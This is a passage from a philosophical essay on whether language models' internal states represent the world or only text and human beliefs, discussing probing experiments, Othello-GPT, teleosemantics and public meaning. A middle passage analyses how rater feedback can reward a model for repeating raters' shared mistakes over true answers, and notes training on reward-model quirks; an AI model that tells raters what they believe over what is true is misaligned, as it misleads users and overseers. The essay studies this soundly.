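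Even a clear result in favour of the true capitals would leave doubt about whether the model's states are about the world. "Sydney" may be the word that appears most often with "Australia", but most writers put "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". A model that had learned which words follow whole phrases would get this right from text alone. The experiment can therefore rule out simple co-occurrence as an explanation, but not more detailed statistics. More detailed statistics agree more closely with the facts that people write about, which leaves fewer cases where the text and the world differ enough to test the model. Poland's unnoticed move would be such a case, but real ones are rare and don't last long.

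Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this experiment in *More than Correlation* (2023). They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the vectors of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved a city's vector along the probe's directions, either towards or away from the position matching the city's true coordinates, and asked the model which country the city was in. Moving the vector away made the answers much worse, while moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

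Williams has two objections. Both models had been trained only to predict text, so the fair measure was the probability of the words that people write, and Chen and colleagues measured truth. They also altered only the match with geography and never compared it with a match to word statistics. This second objection seems the more serious, because the two matches are hard to alter separately. Places in the same region share vocabulary, so pushing Tokyo's vector away from Japan's coordinates probably also pushes it away from the words that go with Japan. Either explanation then predicts worse answers about countries. (The first objection may matter less in practice, since most text puts Tokyo in Japan.)

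The edited boards in Othello-GPT are better evidence that the network doesn't rely only on surface statistics. Its moves fit the edited boards even when no legal game could produce them, so it can't simply have copied what usually comes next in its training games. But Othello doesn't raise the difficulty that Poland does, because a list of moves determines the board completely, so the board can't change while the text stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that a network can use the structure behind its text, but not what its output would follow if that structure no longer matched the world.

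### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have states about the world. They rely on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which a state represents something because evolution or learning gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for doing so. Similarly, a state represents the world only if it carries information about the world and was selected because it does.

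They think the first requirement is easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, and the model gets information about it through their writing. Most people know about enriched uranium only from other people, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

They give two arguments for the second requirement. The simpler one concerns training after pretraining. Suppose judges pick the more accurate answer from each pair, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more likely. Internal states survive this process because they help the model give accurate answers, so their function is to track the facts. They can have this function and still sometimes fail at it, so occasional mistakes don't count against the argument.

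Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's output means anything, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having states that are about something. Many simple animals have states that represent their surroundings, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states.

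Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can select for states about the world. There are many more descriptions than situations, so a model saves capacity by keeping track of the situation. If writers name the capitals of 200 countries in 50 phrasings, memorizing every combination takes 10,000 associations, while learning the capitals and the phrasings separately takes 250. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, here predicting the next word, from an *ultimate* function that it fulfils by doing so. Their main example is Othello-GPT, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

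What people write about a country's capital depends on which city they believe it is. Their belief is nearly always correct, but once we know what they believe, knowing the true capital usually doesn't help us predict their sentences any better. Training a model to predict text efficiently therefore favours learning the belief over the fact wherever the two differ. This doesn't apply to text that bypasses belief, such as a table of surveyed coordinates or the log of an automatic weather station.

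*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) makes a related challenge from within teleosemantics. It argues that the vectors of models with pretraining alone represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training makes them represent human beliefs, as expressed in text and in raters' judgements, so at neither stage do they represent the world. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly argues that a model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate it. Unlike a frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows, whatever anyone thinks, a model that gives a false answer is still rewarded as long as the rater believes it.

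A simple calculation supports the challengers. Suppose raters are right about 950 of 1,000 questions and approve any answer that matches their own view. A model that always gives the true answer gets approval 950 times, and one that always gives the raters' answer gets it 1,000 times. The two models differ only on the 50 questions that raters get wrong, and on those, training rewards agreeing with the raters. This assumes that the raters make the same mistakes, since independent mistakes are harder for a model to learn.

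Three questions separate the possible targets:

| Question | Text | Raters' beliefs | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Poland's capital, just after the move? | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kraków |
| What is Australia's capital? | Sydney, by simple co-occurrence | Canberra, if they check | Canberra |
| Which is further north, Rome or Philadelphia? | Rome, in tables of coordinates | Philadelphia, for most people | Rome |

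But representing people's beliefs is different from sharing them. A student who learns from an old textbook that Poland's capital is Kraków has a false belief about Poland, not a true belief about the textbook. If a model's states work like the student's, then a model that copies a human mistake is wrong about Poland, and its states are about the world. Anyone who argues that the states are only about people's beliefs needs a reason to treat the model differently from the student.

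One possible reason is that the student would give up the belief on hearing of the move. A chatbot that reads about the move in its prompt will probably answer "Kraków" too. This doesn't help much, because a pure predictor of text would do the same, since people who have just read that the capital is Kraków tend to write "Kraków".

Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion are a clearer case. In 2026, looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the model perceives and does with whether it succeeds. If a gripper misses a cup, the cup stays on the table whatever a rater believes. They think adding images or a body is not enough. A model that learns only to match pictures with captions has no standard of success beyond the matching, and sending commands to a robot doesn't help a language model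 unless the results change the model's weights.

### Identical models with different histories

If what a system represents depends on its history, two identical systems can represent different things. Søgaard finds this absurd. Suppose a model is already so good that training it on human feedback changes none of its weights. If only the feedback makes its states refer to the world, then the tuned model's states refer to the world and the original's don't, though their weights are identical. If people upload and copy both models, the internet could fill with identical files, only some of which refer to the world.

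Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a version of this consequence. They say that if random numbers happened to produce an exact duplicate of a trained model, the duplicate's states would represent nothing, because nothing would have selected them, though it could acquire representations fairly quickly through further training.

The consequence is less strange for maps. The same drawing could map four American cities in one atlas and four Kazakh towns in another, depending on what each mapmaker was drawing. Søgaard's example is harder to accept because the feedback changed nothing. But the feedback may have given the developers a reason to keep the weights as they were, and on Shea's theory, helping a system persist can also establish a function. In any case, Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that pretraining may sometimes be enough for a model to refer, which is a weaker claim than that only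 tuned models refer.

A theory that looks only at where a model's data came from has trouble explaining how well the model has learned. Søgaard imagines two models that see the sentence "Benny slams the door" during training. One learns to associate "slams" with "door", and the other associates "Benny" with "door". The first seems to understand the sentence better, but the theory can't explain why, because both models have the same data. Søgaard therefore favours a mixed view, in which internal structure fixes the reference of some concepts, such as colours, and links to other speakers fix the reference of others, such as proper names.

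### What pairs a vector with a thing

Structure alone can't determine which city a name refers to. Suppose a community speaks English exactly as we do, except that it calls Reno "Toronto" and Toronto "Reno". If its writers described the same world, their text would be ours with the two names swapped. A model trained on it from corresponding starting points would have the same geometry as one trained on our text, but with the two names' vectors swapped. The arrangement of the vectors therefore doesn't show that "Reno" means a city in Nevada for us and a city in Ontario for them.

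The obvious source of this pairing is the public meaning of words. A model produces a certain vector when it reads "Reno", and English speakers use "Reno" for a city in Nevada. Together these facts pair the vector with the city, so no one has to decide what each vector stands for. Speakers depend on one another in much the same way. Someone who has only heard of Reno can still ask where it is, because other people's use of the name connects the question to the city.

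Several authors think this leaves the model out. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the step from a model's output to the world as an interpretation by human users. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) emphasizes that text-only models reach truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They reject the reply that a model can borrow the meanings of words by deferring to other speakers.

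These arguments concern slightly different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about a model's outputs, and a state inside the model might represent a city even if the sentence the model prints has no literal meaning. Dependence on people can also mean dependence on a language's speakers or on a particular user. The pairing of "Reno" with the city depends on how English speakers use the name, not on who reads the answer. If a user mistakenly thinks Reno is in Arizona, the target of the model's vector is still the city in Nevada.

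Public meaning still doesn't establish that the vector represents the city. It makes the city a candidate, but the same facts make the word "Reno" a candidate too. A program that counts letters also has a state for the name "Reno", and that state is surely about only the name. As Søgaard points out, a model can easily be linked to other speakers. A model that has learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops has the same link to human writers as one that has learned geography. So public meaning can determine which city a vector is about, if it is about one, but whether it is about one depends on how the vector is used.

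Public meaning also can't determine what a state is about if the state doesn't correspond to a word. A probe's direction for latitude isn't the vector for any name, so its target has to come from how it orders the places that do have names. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that match no human concept, since its training differs so much from a human life. Neither a dictionary nor a user could match those states to their features. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the further possibility that human reference is only one of several kinds of reference. If so, a model's lack of direct perception can't by itself settle whether its states are about the world.

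### States about both

A model's states may represent the text in some uses and the world in others, just as the photocopied hiking map can represent different things depending on its use. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw, the model's link between Poland and Warsaw would accurately represent how people write but not Poland itself. These judgments don't contradict each other because they apply to different tasks.

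On Shea's theory, as Søgaard explains it, a match gives a state its content only if the match explains the system's success *without mediation*. This condition seems to rule out content about the world for a model that predicts words, because matching the world helps such a model only because writers' words match the world. The content would instead be about text. When the task is to answer truthfully, however, matching the text helps only because the text matches the world, so the content would be about the world. A chatbot is trained in both ways and may use the same vectors for both, so it would be arbitrary to say that its states are about only the text or only the world.

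Such a view risks making the model's states about too many things. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict raters' choices, and then use its scores to guide the training. Success in training therefore also depends on matching the reward model, including any quirks it has. If a state were about everything that success in training depends on, the vector for Warsaw would be about words, beliefs, a reward model and a city at once.

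A sensible restriction is to count a link only if matching it more closely, while the other matches stay the same, would make the model more successful at one of its tasks. This extends Williams's experiment to more than two candidates. In the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams calls it a live empirical possibility that text-based models represent the world in this way, but asks researchers to carefully rule out the less ambitious alternatives. The answer may differ by subject. A model could use a real match with the world for capitals, where developers have rewarded correct answers, but rely only on word statistics for the position of a village that no rater has asked about.
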